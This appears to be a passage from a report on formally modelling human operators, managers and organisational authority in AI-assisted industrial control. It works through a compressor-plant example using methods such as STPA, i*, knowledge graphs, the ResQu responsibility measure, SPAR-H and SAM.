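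A human digital twin goes further and simulates the person's actions. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a twin built from a cognitive architecture and eye-tracking data was compared with 11 participants who had to bring a disturbed process back under control. The twin identified the cause and took the necessary actions, and its behaviour generally matched that of the human operators. However, the experiment was narrow, with few participants and one kind of task, and a match on a disturbance the modellers chose is weak evidence of how the twin would perform on unforeseen faults.

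Hajnorouzi and colleagues use a learned model to decide when automation should take over from a person. In their example, an ACT-R program simulates a driver following another car. It chooses an acceleration based on the time gap, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. A learning algorithm gives the program sequences of time gaps and records its responses. Two sequences lead to the same state if the driver responds identically to everything that follows. The algorithm then compares its model with the ACT-R driver on random sequences and adds detail wherever they differ. With four levels of time gap, the learned model had 13 states and 52 transitions.

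The next step is again a game, in which the automation can do nothing, give the driver a hint or brake, but cannot control the driver, the car ahead or the sensor errors. A program searches for a strategy that prevents a collision in every case the model allows. Under the resulting strategy, the automation does nothing when the gap is safe, gives a hint when the risk is low and brakes when the risk is high. If no safe strategy exists, the designers can add detail to the model of the driver or give the automation more powers.

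A compressor version might first leave the operator alone, then repeat an urgent warning, and finally stop the machine. The design could then move between human in the loop and human on the loop as conditions change. But the guarantee holds only for people who behave like the learned model, and the driving study's model came from a simulated driver. Hajnorouzi and colleagues added the timing by hand and have not yet applied the full cycle of testing and refinement. They also note that existing methods of this type usually assume the automation can observe the person's entire mental state, which they call unrealistic.

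### Does the model need to watch the operator?

Workers may reasonably object to models that depend on their heartbeats or eye movements. This objection applies mainly to systems that estimate a particular person's stress, fatigue or attention during a shift. It does not apply to all four families, because the hold-button check uses no data about any individual, and a plant can estimate opportunity from rosters and alarm records.

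Such systems are technically possible, but less dependable than the number of sensors on the market might suggest. Pereira and colleagues describe a network of wearable sensors that used heart signals, skin temperature and movement to predict physical fatigue in 43 workers at a manufacturing site. The predictions were much less accurate when researchers applied a model trained on one demographic group to another. Wearable sensors can also hinder movement and change how people behave, so some researchers instead infer posture from ordinary video, though so far mostly under controlled conditions.

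Mental workload matters more in a control room, and it is harder to measure. Pereira and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found no reliable way to assess it across different workplaces. Brain recordings are precise but need special equipment, and movement disturbs them. Questionnaires interrupt the work or rely on memory. Heart-rate variability and skin conductance are more practical indirect measures, but few datasets come from real industrial work.

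EU law limits what a company may infer from such signals. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The Act's recitals list happiness, anger and shame as examples of emotions, but exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. They mention systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The ban therefore does not cover a camera that estimates an operator's tiredness from their eyelids, but it does cover one that estimates their frustration, unless an exception applies.

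Stress and mental workload are harder to classify because the recital mentions neither. A company using measured stress in a model of willingness would be wise to assume that it needs the safety exception. Relying on that exception would be easier to defend if the software used the estimate to delay minor alarms than if a manager used it to rank staff. Data protection law also applies, and measurements of heart rate or fatigue may count as health data, which are subject to stricter rules.

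A company also has to decide who learns of the estimate and how to respond to it. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* distinguishes interventions, which the aircraft makes to support the pilot, from preventive actions, which it only suggests. Other people, such as air traffic controllers, would receive a notification so that they could adjust their own work. These proposals are exploratory. In the compressor plant, the notification would go to a colleague or supervisor, and an operator might accept it more readily if it went to a colleague.

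Process logs are a less intrusive source of data. They already record when alarms sounded, which screens the operator opened and which commands followed. *NLP-Based Approach for Predicting HMI State Sequences Towards Monitoring Operator Situational Awareness* uses such logs to predict sequences of interface states, with the aim of monitoring how well an operator's understanding matches the state of the process. The AI Act defines emotion recognition systems as working from biometric data, which includes behavioural characteristics. Analysing an operator's typing rhythm to judge their mood could therefore still meet this definition, but a record of alarms and commands seems much further from it.

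Logs can still be used to monitor individual operators, since the roster shows who was on duty when a response was late. A plant can reduce this risk by modelling the workload at the console instead of the operator's condition. On the compressor's busy night, the plant would need only the alarm log and typical handling times to predict that other alarms will take up twelve of the operator's twenty minutes, whoever is on duty.

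## How can managers, roles and authority be written into a design?

On a busy night, the compressor operator has twenty minutes and spends four of them getting permission to stop the machine. This delay comes from the production manager's rule about phoning first, so a better model of the operator would not explain it. To include the delay in the design, engineers have to describe the organisation as well as the operator.

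### Keeping the organisation in the loop

Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that people can control AI at work only if their organisation supports that control, an idea called keeping the organisation in the loop. Herrmann and a colleague first developed the idea from research at two vehicle factories that were introducing predictive maintenance.

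At a German car manufacturer's chassis plant with about 1,500 employees, a project team worked out which sensor patterns should trigger a warning. The team relied on staff experience at first, and later saw that machine learning could take over this job. Interviews in 2017 with a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner yielded 77 challenges.

An operator who received a warning had to inspect the machine, decide whether it needed repair, and then find specialists and spare parts. A weekend repair could also mean negotiating with the works council, which represents employees. Unclear cases went to a team meeting. False warnings were so common that operators often collected warnings and dealt with the urgent ones first.

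Managers and operators disagreed about who should be able to change the software. Managers considered letting only a few "key users" do so, partly because they feared that operators would alter the warning thresholds to give themselves less work. Operators worried that key users would know too little about individual machines. Both concerns are reasonable, but if operators cannot correct the software, the plant loses some of what they know about the software's mistakes.

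The other factory employed about 15,000 people and mainly made small commercial vehicles. Senior management started the project there and decided to control all the robots centrally from headquarters. This decision required a great deal of coordination and led to many technical problems, some of them expensive.

From these cases, Herrmann and the colleague derived four connected loops. The right-hand column applies them to the compressor plant.

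| Loop | What people do | Compressor example |
|---|---|---|
| Using the AI | Assess its output and decide how to respond | The operator checks the bearing forecast |
| Customising the AI | Adjust thresholds, add data or retrain it | A technician corrects the settings after a false warning |
| Doing the original task | Carry out the work that the AI supports | A crew replaces the bearing |
| Responding to changes in context | Deal with new suppliers, contracts or equipment | A new lubricant changes the normal bearing temperature |

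Every warning calls for two decisions, whether to repair the machine and whether to adjust the software. If the crew opens the compressor and finds a healthy bearing, but nobody tells the technician who maintains the software, the operator will keep getting the same false warning. The operator is still involved in each stop, but has no way to improve the next forecast.

Herrmann's 2026 paper replaces the second factory with a pump manufacturer's customer service team, which already used machine learning to detect unusual readings from customers' pumps. The team's service technicians and data analysts work out together why the software has flagged a pump. They then add a rule to a simpler program, which can show the rule behind each of its warnings.

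The paper also describes ten patterns for organising work with AI, and eight dimensions along which a company can choose how much effort to put in. For quality management, the lowest level is to test the AI when the company introduces it, and the highest is to check it continuously in all relevant business processes. Herrmann hypothesises that more effort leaves people with more control, although it also involves more people whose interests may conflict.

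Herrmann says that the patterns and dimensions are not "empirically derived or substantiated", so a company should treat them as options to consider. The factory interviews are better evidence that one warning can involve many roles, but they did not measure whether better coordination prevented breakdowns. The research presents its results in prose, tables and overview diagrams, but a design team needs a stricter notation to check systematically for a missing permission or an unread report.

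### Who depends on whom

The modelling language i\* (pronounced "i star") represents an organisation as a set of actors who depend on one another. Most modelling languages for software describe what a system does. According to the *iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016), i\* was meant to cover why people want something, who is involved and how else they might achieve it. Beginners struggled to learn the language because it had so many variants, so the guide defines a common core.

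A dependency in i\* connects an actor who needs something, the thing needed, and the actor expected to provide it. The compressor operator depends on the manager for permission and on the planner for the sensor's repair history. The manager depends on the operator to keep output up. *Sequencing Participatory Action Research and i\* Modeling Framework in Capturing Multiple Roles* (2014) points out that UML covers only actors directly involved in operating a system. The manager never uses the warning software, so they could easily be missing from a UML diagram, but they belong in an i\* model because the operator needs their permission.

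A second type of i\* diagram shows each actor's reasons. For the manager, it could record that the rule about phoning helps avoid needless stops but makes it harder to stop a failing machine in time. The team could then add alternatives, such as phoning after the stop, and compare how they affect both aims.

Responsibility modelling starts from duties instead of goals. *What's my role?* (2024) distinguishes four senses of responsibility: the duties of a role, causing an outcome, legal liability and moral blame. It concentrates on role duties, offering a notation for them and applying it to two AI-based systems where failure could be dangerous. The models exposed gaps and conflicts between duties and made it clearer who carried the risk.

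A team could do a simple version of this check by listing the information and authority each duty requires and comparing them with what the responsible person has.

| Duty | Who has it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the forecast is credible | Operator | The sensor's repair history |
| Stop a failing compressor in time | Operator | Authority to act without phoning |
| Tell the control room about refitted sensors | Nobody | A responsible person |
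| Decide whether a stop is worth the lost output | Production manager | The vibration readings |

The table has an entry in every row, although each of the three people may be doing what their job description requires. If the manager drops the rule about phoning, the second entry disappears. The check therefore responds to changes in information and authority, two of the items that an underformalised description leaves out. It does not account for time, because a duty looks the same whether the operator has two minutes for it or twenty.

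### People, rules and machines in one data structure

Dependencies and duties are more useful to software if they are connected to the data about the equipment. One approach is to write a metamodel, which specifies the kinds of element a model may contain and the relations allowed between them. *A Meta-Model of Cyber-Physical-Social System* extends an earlier metamodel of cyber-physical systems to include people. It describes a factory as

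⟨*CPSS*, *CPS*, *SOS*, *P*, *C*, *R*ₚ, *R*꜀, *R*ₛ⟩.

*CPSS* is a set of cyber-physical-social systems. Each combines a cyber-physical system from the set *CPS* with a social system from the set *SOS*. Each social system contains one or more people. *P* and *C* are the physical and computing components, and the three *R* terms are physical, computing and social relations. The smallest system has one machine, one computing component and one person. A social relation exists when information or knowledge passes between people, directly or through a device.

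This scheme classes the phone call to the manager as a social relation through a device, but it would class a personal call the same way. The definition of a social system mentions people's "cognition, preferences, motivation and behaviour", but the formal description has no variables for them. It also has no element for a role or a permission, so the operator, planner and manager are represented only as three humans. People therefore appear in the data structure but are still underformalised. The paper illustrates the metamodel only with an abstract aerospace plant of three machines, and states that the metamodel needs further development.

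A knowledge graph can be more specific, because it stores each fact as two items and a named relation between them. Krause, Paulheim and colleagues (2024), in *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs*, define it as a set of items *V* and a set of facts *E*, where

*E* ⊆ *V* × *R* × *V*

and *R* contains the permitted relations. For the compressor plant, the facts might include:

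- (operator, decides on, bearing forecast)
- (stop command, needs permission from, production manager)
- (bearing forecast, relies on, vibration sensor)
- (vibration sensor, has record, refit report)
- (planner, can read, refit report)

Software could search this graph for cases where the person deciding on a forecast can't read a record about the equipment behind the forecast. It would find the refit report, and the plant could then give the operator access to it. The same search would work for every other sensor, so nobody would need to anticipate this particular problem.

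Drawing on Teaming.AI, a European manufacturing project, Krause and colleagues list six kinds of knowledge that such a graph should cover: products and equipment, processes, policies, observations such as sensor readings, context, and interactions between people and AI. Sensor readings belong in the lower layers of the graph, and policies and decision rules in the higher ones. They recommend building the graph one use at a time from shared core concepts, because building a complete graph of a factory at once would be expensive and risky.

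Krause and colleagues also compare two ways of describing a process. A team can specify every step, such as "check, phone, stop", or state only the constraints, such as "no stop without permission, except in an emergency". Constraints leave people more freedom and suit diagnosis, where the next step depends on what they find. But Krause and colleagues could easily describe most of their scenarios as steps, which are also easier for people to understand.

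A graph like this contains the rule about phoning but cannot predict how long the manager will take to answer, or whether they will refuse. Someone also has to keep it up to date. If the manager cancels the rule by email and nobody edits the graph, the software will keep showing operators the instruction to phone.

### Treating management as part of the control system

A manager who gives or refuses permission controls the operator, much as the operator controls the compressor. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards, describes both relationships in the same way. It is based on a theory that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, in which safety depends on how people, technology and their surroundings interact. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that older methods look mainly for broken components,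 while STPA can also uncover accidents in which every component works correctly but the combination is unsafe.

The method has four steps, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) explain in *From Silos to Systems*. Analysts first list losses, meaning harm to something a stakeholder values, and hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to those losses. At the compressor plant, the losses might be an injury, a wrecked machine and a missed delivery. One hazard is a compressor running with a failing bearing, and another is a healthy compressor standing idle when the plant needs it.

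Next, they draw the control structure, with the most powerful controllers at the top. Control actions go down the diagram and feedback goes up. Every controller has a process model (its picture of what it controls) and a control algorithm (how it chooses what to do). In this version of the example, the company has given the production manager a monthly output target.

| Controller | Control action | Controls | Feedback |
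|---|---|---|---|
| Company management | Sets the output target | Production manager | Monthly output figures |
| Production manager | Gives permission to stop | Operator | The operator's phone call |
| Operator | Stops the compressor | Compressor | Live readings, alarms and the AI's forecast |
| Maintenance planner | Orders repairs | Technicians | Repair reports |

This table already reveals a missing connection, because repair reports reach the planner but not the operator or the AI.

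In the third step, analysts consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists them in general terms, and the table shows how they apply to the operator and the manager.

| How the action is unsafe | Operator's stop command | Manager's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The operator lets a failing compressor run | The manager refuses a necessary stop |
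| Given when it causes a hazard | The operator stops a healthy compressor because of a loose sensor | The manager approves a needless stop before an urgent delivery |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The operator stops the machine after the bearing breaks | The manager calls back after fifteen minutes |
| Ends too soon or lasts too long | The operator restarts before anyone has inspected the bearing | The manager withdraws permission before the inspection |

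The STPA handbook, as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), tells analysts to assume a "worst-case environment", so they can't dismiss the late call by arguing that the manager usually answers quickly.

Finally, the analysts ask why someone might take the unsafe action. The mammography paper lists common causes for human operators: missing, late or unclear feedback, mistaken beliefs about how the system behaves, and errors in procedures or other instructions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which applies STPA to public-sector algorithms, gives the example of a human safeguard that fails under operational pressure.

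These causes could all apply to the compressor plant's manager. The manager can't see the vibration readings and hears about them only from the operator. After several false alarms, the manager may also believe that the forecasts are usually wrong. The output target adds pressure to keep the machine running, because it counts the hours lost to a stop but not the cost of repairing a broken machine.

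A rough calculation shows how the target could lead to a refusal. Suppose that a stop costs six hours of output. If the bearing breaks, the plant loses 20 hours of output, and the repair costs as much as another 40. If *p* is the chance that the bearing will fail without a stop, the company gains by stopping when

60*p* > 6, or *p* > 10%.

For a manager who considers only the output target, the condition is

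20*p* > 6, or *p* > 30%.

When the forecast gives a 20% chance of failure, this manager will refuse a stop that would benefit the company, even if the AI, the phone and the compressor's controls are all working correctly. These numbers are invented. STPA does not produce probabilities, which have to come from numerical risk models that include management factors.

Each cause suggests a requirement for the design. Counting repair costs against the manager's target would lower the manager's threshold to 10%. The plant could also let the operator stop the compressor if the manager has not answered within two minutes. On the busy night, the operator would then need 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 minutes and would stop the compressor with one minute to spare. This second rule would not help if the manager refused.

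STPA describes all relationships as control and feedback. Rismani and colleagues note that this misses collaborative decisions and social influence, such as a respected colleague's opinion. The results also depend on the analysts, who may leave out the output target if management commissioned the study. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare results. They used STPA on three AI systems and found that its steps worked with some adaptation, but they did not test whether the analyses prevented harm.

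### When advice becomes an instruction

One of the three systems was an early warning tool, under development in the Netherlands, that estimates premature babies' risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It was designed to support clinicians, who make the final decision. A warning is feedback if clinicians are free to ignore it. But Rismani and colleagues found that when clinicians had to use the tool, it limited their decisions and in effect became a controller, although its official role was still decision support.

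The same could happen at the compressor plant. Suppose the manager, tired of being woken up, makes a new rule that the operator must stop the compressor whenever the AI is more than 90% confident that a bearing will fail. The screen and the stop button stay the same, and the operator is still in the loop because the compressor runs until they press the button. But the AI is now above the operator in the control structure, because its forecast has become an instruction.

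Analysts then have to ask the same questions about the AI as they asked about the manager, including when it might give the wrong instruction and what feedback it receives. The AI receives no repair reports, so it cannot take into account that a technician has just refitted the sensor. Under the old rule, an operator who doubted the reading could leave the compressor running and send someone to look, but the new rule would make that disobedience. A company might have much the same effect without a formal order if it made operators justify their decision in writing whenever they rejected a recommendation, but not when they accepted one.

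AI also changes after the company introduces it, which Rismani and colleagues identify as a source of hazards that standard STPA does not usually consider. If the supplier retrains the compressor software and more forecasts exceed 90%, the AI will control more of the plant's stops, even though nobody has changed the rule.

The finding shows that a workplace rule can change an AI system's role without any change to the software. It comes from an analysis of how the hospital tool would fit into clinical work. The analysis didn't count how often clinicians followed the tool, and it doesn't show how often workplace rules have this effect.

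### How much does the operator affect the outcome?

A control diagram shows who can make a decision, but not how much difference that person makes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate this. Their measure uses entropy, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, entropy is

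*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A choice between two equally likely outcomes has an entropy of 1, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If *Z* is the action that finally takes place, the person's share of responsibility is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | automation) / *H*(*Z*).

The top of the fraction is the uncertainty that remains about the action once everything the automation measured, concluded and selected is known. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the person. If the AI only makes a recommendation *Y* and the operator always makes the final choice *X*, the formula becomes

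Resp = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*).

In an invented example, the compressor's AI recommends a stop in half of all doubtful cases. The operator rejects a share *e* of its recommendations, and is equally likely to reject either kind. Then *H*(*X*) is 1, and

Resp = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

| Recommendations rejected | Operator's share of responsibility |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
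| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% |

The operator presses the button for every stop and may have to answer for all of them, which Douer and Meyer call role responsibility. They call the operator's share in determining what happens causal responsibility, and it is only 8% for an operator who rejects one recommendation in a hundred. They conclude that a policy of keeping humans in the loop can be misleading, because it may make people accountable for outcomes they hardly affect.

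Their main example is a weapon system that identifies targets and needs an operator's involvement before it attacks. They assume that the operator is rational and knows how accurate the automation is. The operator's share then depends largely on how well the operator and the automation each distinguish targets from other objects. If the automation's score for this ability is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. When the two are equally good, the operator's share is 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor.

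Incentives also affect the operator's share of responsibility. When the automation was three times as sensitive as the operator and both weighed errors similarly, the operator's share was under 10%. It rose to 40–50% when their thresholds for acting differed by more than a factor of ten, because the operator then had reason to distrust even an accurate recommendation. In the compressor plant, an operator under pressure to meet the output target might reject more recommendations to stop, which would raise the operator's measured responsibility while making the plant less safe.

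A high score therefore doesn't indicate good oversight. An operator who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would score 100%, and one who always did the opposite of what it recommended would score zero. The measure is also an average, so an operator whose one rejection in a hundred prevents an explosion still scores 8%.

The model also leaves out time, so it can give the same score to a human in the loop and a human on the loop. It assumes the operator always makes a choice, so it does not capture the difference between Baum and Laux's gate and switch when the operator is too busy to respond.

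In a laboratory experiment, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) found that the model's predictions correlated strongly with how much people contributed to decisions and with how responsible they felt. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the model to a real-world setting. The experiment supports using the responsibility measure to predict how people work with a decision aid, but a control room adds competing alarms and a manager who can say no. A plant could still calculate the measure from its own records of recommendations and stops. If the result were 8%, the company would have good reason to check whether the operator's approval added anything, before naming the operator as the person responsible.

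### Written rules and actual work

A precise model of roles can still misrepresent how an organisation works in practice. Hollnagel and Dekker's distinction between work as imagined and work as done applies to managers' rules as much as to operating manuals. Herrmann similarly argues that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. At the chassis plant, a chart showing the operator inspecting the machine after each warning would have left out that operators collected warnings and put them in order.

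Suppose that the compressor plant's night operators stopped phoning years ago, and that the manager says nothing as long as deliveries arrive on time. An STPA based on the written rule would include a delay that no longer exists. It would also miss that the company can blame an operator for breaking a rule everybody ignores if a stop turns out to be needless. After seeing this happen once, the other operators may start phoning again, even on a night when the delay is dangerous.

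One remedy is to build the model with the people who do the work. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* reports an exercise in which participants carried out parts of an STPA. *Sequencing Participatory Action Research and i\* Modeling Framework in Capturing Multiple Roles* combines i\* with a research method that involves the people under study. The compressor team could also compare the phone log with the record of stop commands. If operators phoned before only four of the last ten stops, the team should analyse the plant both with and without the call.

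Part of the objection still holds, because operators may not mention a shortcut if they expect management to ban it, and Herrmann considers informal communication very hard to specify. Working practices will also keep changing after the team has finished its diagram. But an operator who sees a diagram with "phone the manager" as a compulsory step can at least point out that nobody does it, which is harder when the design document lists only "human review".

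## Can people and organisations enter the risk calculation?

STPA can reveal that an output target might lead a manager to refuse a necessary stop, but it doesn't estimate how often that would happen. A company deciding whether to pay for another safeguard usually needs such an estimate. Human reliability analysis, which the nuclear industry has used for decades, estimates how often people fail at particular tasks. A method called SAM also connects those failures to management decisions. The newest proposal, from December 2025, adds a term for "socio-technical alignment" to the risk equation for systems in which AI advises people.

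### An error rate for each task

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) is a widely used method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC guidance divides it into five steps. The analyst decides whether a task involves diagnosis, action or both, rates the working conditions, and calculates a probability of failure. The analyst then adjusts the probability if an earlier failure makes this one more likely, and applies a minimum value.

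The calculation starts from a base error rate *P*₀, which is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, and multiplies it by eight factors:

*P* = *P*₀ × *F*₁ × *F*₂ × … × *F*₈.

The factors are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. A multiplier of 1 means normal conditions. The official worksheets, published in 2005, give these multipliers for diagnosis (complexity, procedures and fitness for duty are left out here).

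| Factor | Better than normal | Normal | Worse | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.1 or 0.01 | 1 | 10 | Failure is certain |
| Stress | – | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Experience and training | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | – |
| Interface | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Work processes | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | – |

On the busy night in the compressor plant, the operator has four minutes for a check that normally takes five. The nearest category is "barely adequate" time, defined as about two-thirds of what is normally needed, with a multiplier of 10. Stress is high (2), and the interface is poor (10) because the screen doesn't show that a technician refitted the sensor. If the other factors are normal, the multipliers come to 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more negative factors, where *F* is the product of all the multipliers:

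*P* = *P*₀*F* / (*P*₀(*F* − 1) + 1) = 2 / 2.99 = 0.67.

The operator would misjudge the forecast, or fail to judge it in time, on about two such nights in three. The chance of an error in pressing the stop button adds only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. If the manager drops the rule about phoning first, the operator has eight minutes, the time factor returns to 1, and the probability of failure falls to 20%. Showing the repair history on the screen would have the same effect, and doing both would reduce the probability to 2%.

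SPAR-H passes the test for underformalised people on workload, information and error, because changing any of them changes the result. Authority affects the result only if the analyst notices that the phone call takes time. The organisation appears mainly as "work processes", which can at most double the error rate for diagnosis. SPAR-H has no separate factor for an operator's trust in an AI recommendation, so an analyst worried about automation bias has to include it under another factor.

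The multipliers look more exact than their origins justify. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* notes that the method's main documents do not clearly explain where the numbers come from, and sets out to trace them. Most of them go back to an older nuclear method, so applying them to an operator checking a machine-learning forecast is an extrapolation.

### What happened when real crews were tested

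Researchers have compared human reliability analysis with the performance of real control-room crews, which has not been done for most models of operators. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published by the NRC in 2014, summarises work in which 14 licensed crews dealt with simulated nuclear accidents in Halden, Norway. Without seeing the results, 13 teams of analysts predicted how often crews would fail at particular tasks. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not see the predictions.

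One task was to identify and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. All 14 crews succeeded in the basic scenario. In a harder version, the radiation readings that normally indicate a rupture were missing, and seven of the 14 failed. The task and the definition of failure were the same in both scenarios, so a single error rate for "isolates the steam generator" would have been badly wrong in at least one.

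The predictions varied widely between methods. Some were too optimistic about the hardest tasks, where optimism is most dangerous. Many analyses misranked the tasks by difficulty, and some gave probabilities less than a factor of ten apart for tasks of very different difficulty. No method was consistently conservative, which undermines the common practice of using a method assumed to be conservative for a first screening.

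NRC attributes much of the optimism to weak treatment of diagnosis. Analysts often assumed that good emergency procedures would guide crews correctly. But in a difficult loss-of-cooling scenario, two of the three water-level readings were faulty, and crews were so absorbed in restoring the water supply that they did not work out the real levels. Some analysts wrote down the right difficulties but did not raise their error probabilities to match.

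Some predictions were also too pessimistic. Every crew that missed the first deadline for starting emergency cooling still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged, although most analysts had assumed that one failure would make the next more likely. An operator who has made a mistake may still recover when new information arrives.

A second study, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), tested whether analysts using the same method agree. Nine teams applied four methods, each used by at least two teams, to four crews in an American plant's simulator. The analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Their predictions were better than in the international study and mostly followed the order of difficulty, but the teams still disagreed significantly. The two SPAR-H teams agreed less closely than the two using ASEP, another nuclear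 method. Even when teams produced similar numbers, they sometimes expected the crews to fail for different reasons, and fixing the problem requires knowing which reason is right.

Forester and colleagues found that analysts disagreed about which factor should cover a particular difficulty and how severely to rate it. In the compressor example, such disagreements can move the result between 29% and 91%, even when every analyst follows the formula correctly. An analyst who rates the interface as poor because the repair record is missing from the screen gets 67%. Another who rates it as "missing or misleading" gets 91%. A third who treats the missing record as a fault in work processes, and leaves the interface at normal, gets 29%.

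The studies provide little evidence about rare errors. At the 95% confidence level, a task that all 14 crews completed could still have a failure rate of up to 19%, and with four crews the limit is 53%. The evidence is strongest for difficult tasks, where crews failed. It also comes from trained nuclear crews working in teams, not from one person on a night shift in a compressor plant.

### SAM: from management decisions to broken parts

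SPAR-H takes conditions such as time pressure as given. In *The SAM Framework* (system, actions and management), Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996) wanted to include the decisions that create these conditions, because conventional risk analysis concentrated on the physical system and left out its links with the organisation.

The analysis starts with the system. Engineers identify the combinations of events that lead to an accident and estimate their probabilities. They then ask which human actions make each event more or less likely, and finally which management decisions affect those actions. Causes run in the opposite direction, but starting from the accident keeps the analysts from having to examine every decision a company makes. In its simplest form, the calculation is

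P(accident | *M*) = Σ P(*A* | *M*) × P(accident | *A*), summed over the possible actions *A*,

where *M* is a management decision.

For the compressor, *M* could be the production manager's output target. Suppose that under the present target 40% of justified warnings do not lead to a stop, because the manager refuses or the operator doesn't ask, and that this share would fall to 15% if the target also counted repair costs. Suppose also that the bearing breaks in 20% of cases without a stop and never breaks after one. The chance of a breakdown after a justified warning is then 0.40 × 0.20 = 8% under the present target and 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% under the new one. These figures are invented, but the calculation includes the manager's decision, which SPAR-H leaves out.

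SAM also avoids a dispute about what counts as human error. The US National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* gives the example of a structure destroyed by a wave expected once in 500 years. The cause could be bad luck or the designers' choice of too small a safety margin. Statistics on the share of accidents "caused by human error" depend on such labels, whereas SAM requires only an estimate of how a particular decision changes the probabilities.

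*Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell and Murphy, 1996) draws lessons from three applications, including the Piper Alpha oil platform and the space shuttle's heat shield. The clearest published numbers come from a study of anaesthesia, which *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes in detail. The study covered otherwise safe operations, such as knee surgery, in which about one patient in 10,000 died or suffered brain damage because of the anaesthesia.

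An accident begins with an event such as a disconnected oxygen tube. The patient then deteriorates, and the outcome depends on whether the anaesthetist notices the problem, finds its cause and corrects it in time. The model linked the anaesthetist's reaction time to competence and alertness, and linked those to hospital policies. The analysts used statistics for the frequency of the initial events and of accidents overall, and relied on estimates from anaesthetists, surgeons and nurses for the steps in between.

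| Policy | Calculated reduction in patient risk |
|---|---|
| Formal recertification of anaesthetists | 23–29% |
| Regular simulator training | 16% |
| Better supervision of trainee doctors | 14% |
| Limits on time on duty | 6% |

The study began out of concern about drug and alcohol abuse among anaesthetists, but ordinary problems such as distraction and lack of competence accounted for much more of the risk in the model. A hospital that acted on the original concern would have directed its effort at a minor part of the risk. This is a good argument for doing the calculation, if the experts' estimates were roughly right.

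The percentages are model estimates, not reductions measured in hospitals. The 16% for simulator training, for example, assumes that a day's training a year teaches experienced anaesthetists what they have forgotten. If it does, accidents fall from 10 to 8.4 per 100,000 operations. Researchers would need records of more than five million operations under each policy to have an 80% chance of confirming that difference in a standard statistical comparison. Few industrial companies could check a SAM result this way, but they could check the intermediate links, for example by measuring how quickly people detect a fault before and after training.

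### The missing variable

In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) start from the standard definition of risk as a list of accident scenarios *s*, each with its likelihood *f* and consequences *c*. They reviewed standards, textbooks and research on risk evaluation, both for AI and in general, and found no risk expression with an explicit term for the interaction of people, technology and organisation. The closest candidate, from an AI safety textbook, multiplies the probability and severity of each hazard by exposure and vulnerability, but they concluded that it did not explicitly capture the interaction either.

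Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that their review was targeted rather than exhaustive, and it cites neither SPAR-H nor SAM. SPAR-H has had factors for the interface and work processes for two decades, and SAM has linked management to accident probabilities since 1996. Neither is designed for AI or has one term for the whole interaction, so the finding is correct in a narrow sense, but it doesn't show that risk analysts had no way to calculate the effects of people and organisations.

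The proposed equation is

*R* = *STA* × {⟨*s*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ⟩},

where *STA*, socio-technical alignment, is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means that the AI system, the operators and the organisation fit together well and reduce the risk. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, and a higher value increases it. *STA* is in turn a function of three scores:

*STA* = *f*(*STA*ₜₑ꜀ₕ, *STA*ₕᵤₘₐₙ, *STA*ₒᵣ₉).

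The technical score covers matters such as whether the AI's purpose and limits are clear to its users. The human score covers competence, knowledge and trust, and the organisational score covers safety culture and training. (The *f* here is a different quantity from the likelihood *f*ᵢ.)

Flehmig and colleagues do not specify the function that combines the three scores. Suppose a plant scores 0.7 for technology, 0.7 for people and 1.3 for the organisation, all on the same scale as *STA*. The average is 0.9 and the product is 0.64. Both are below 1, so either method would rate the plant as well aligned. But the proposal requires all three parts to be aligned before *STA* can fall below 1, so neither method meets it. Taking the worst score, 1.3, would meet the requirement, but then more competent operators would not change the result until the organisation's score improved.

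The multiplication is also unclear, because a number cannot simply multiply a list of scenarios. If *STA* multiplies every likelihood, it raises them all by the same factor, although a confusing warning screen affects only the accidents in which somebody has to read it. If the likelihoods already include operator error, the calculation could also count that error twice.

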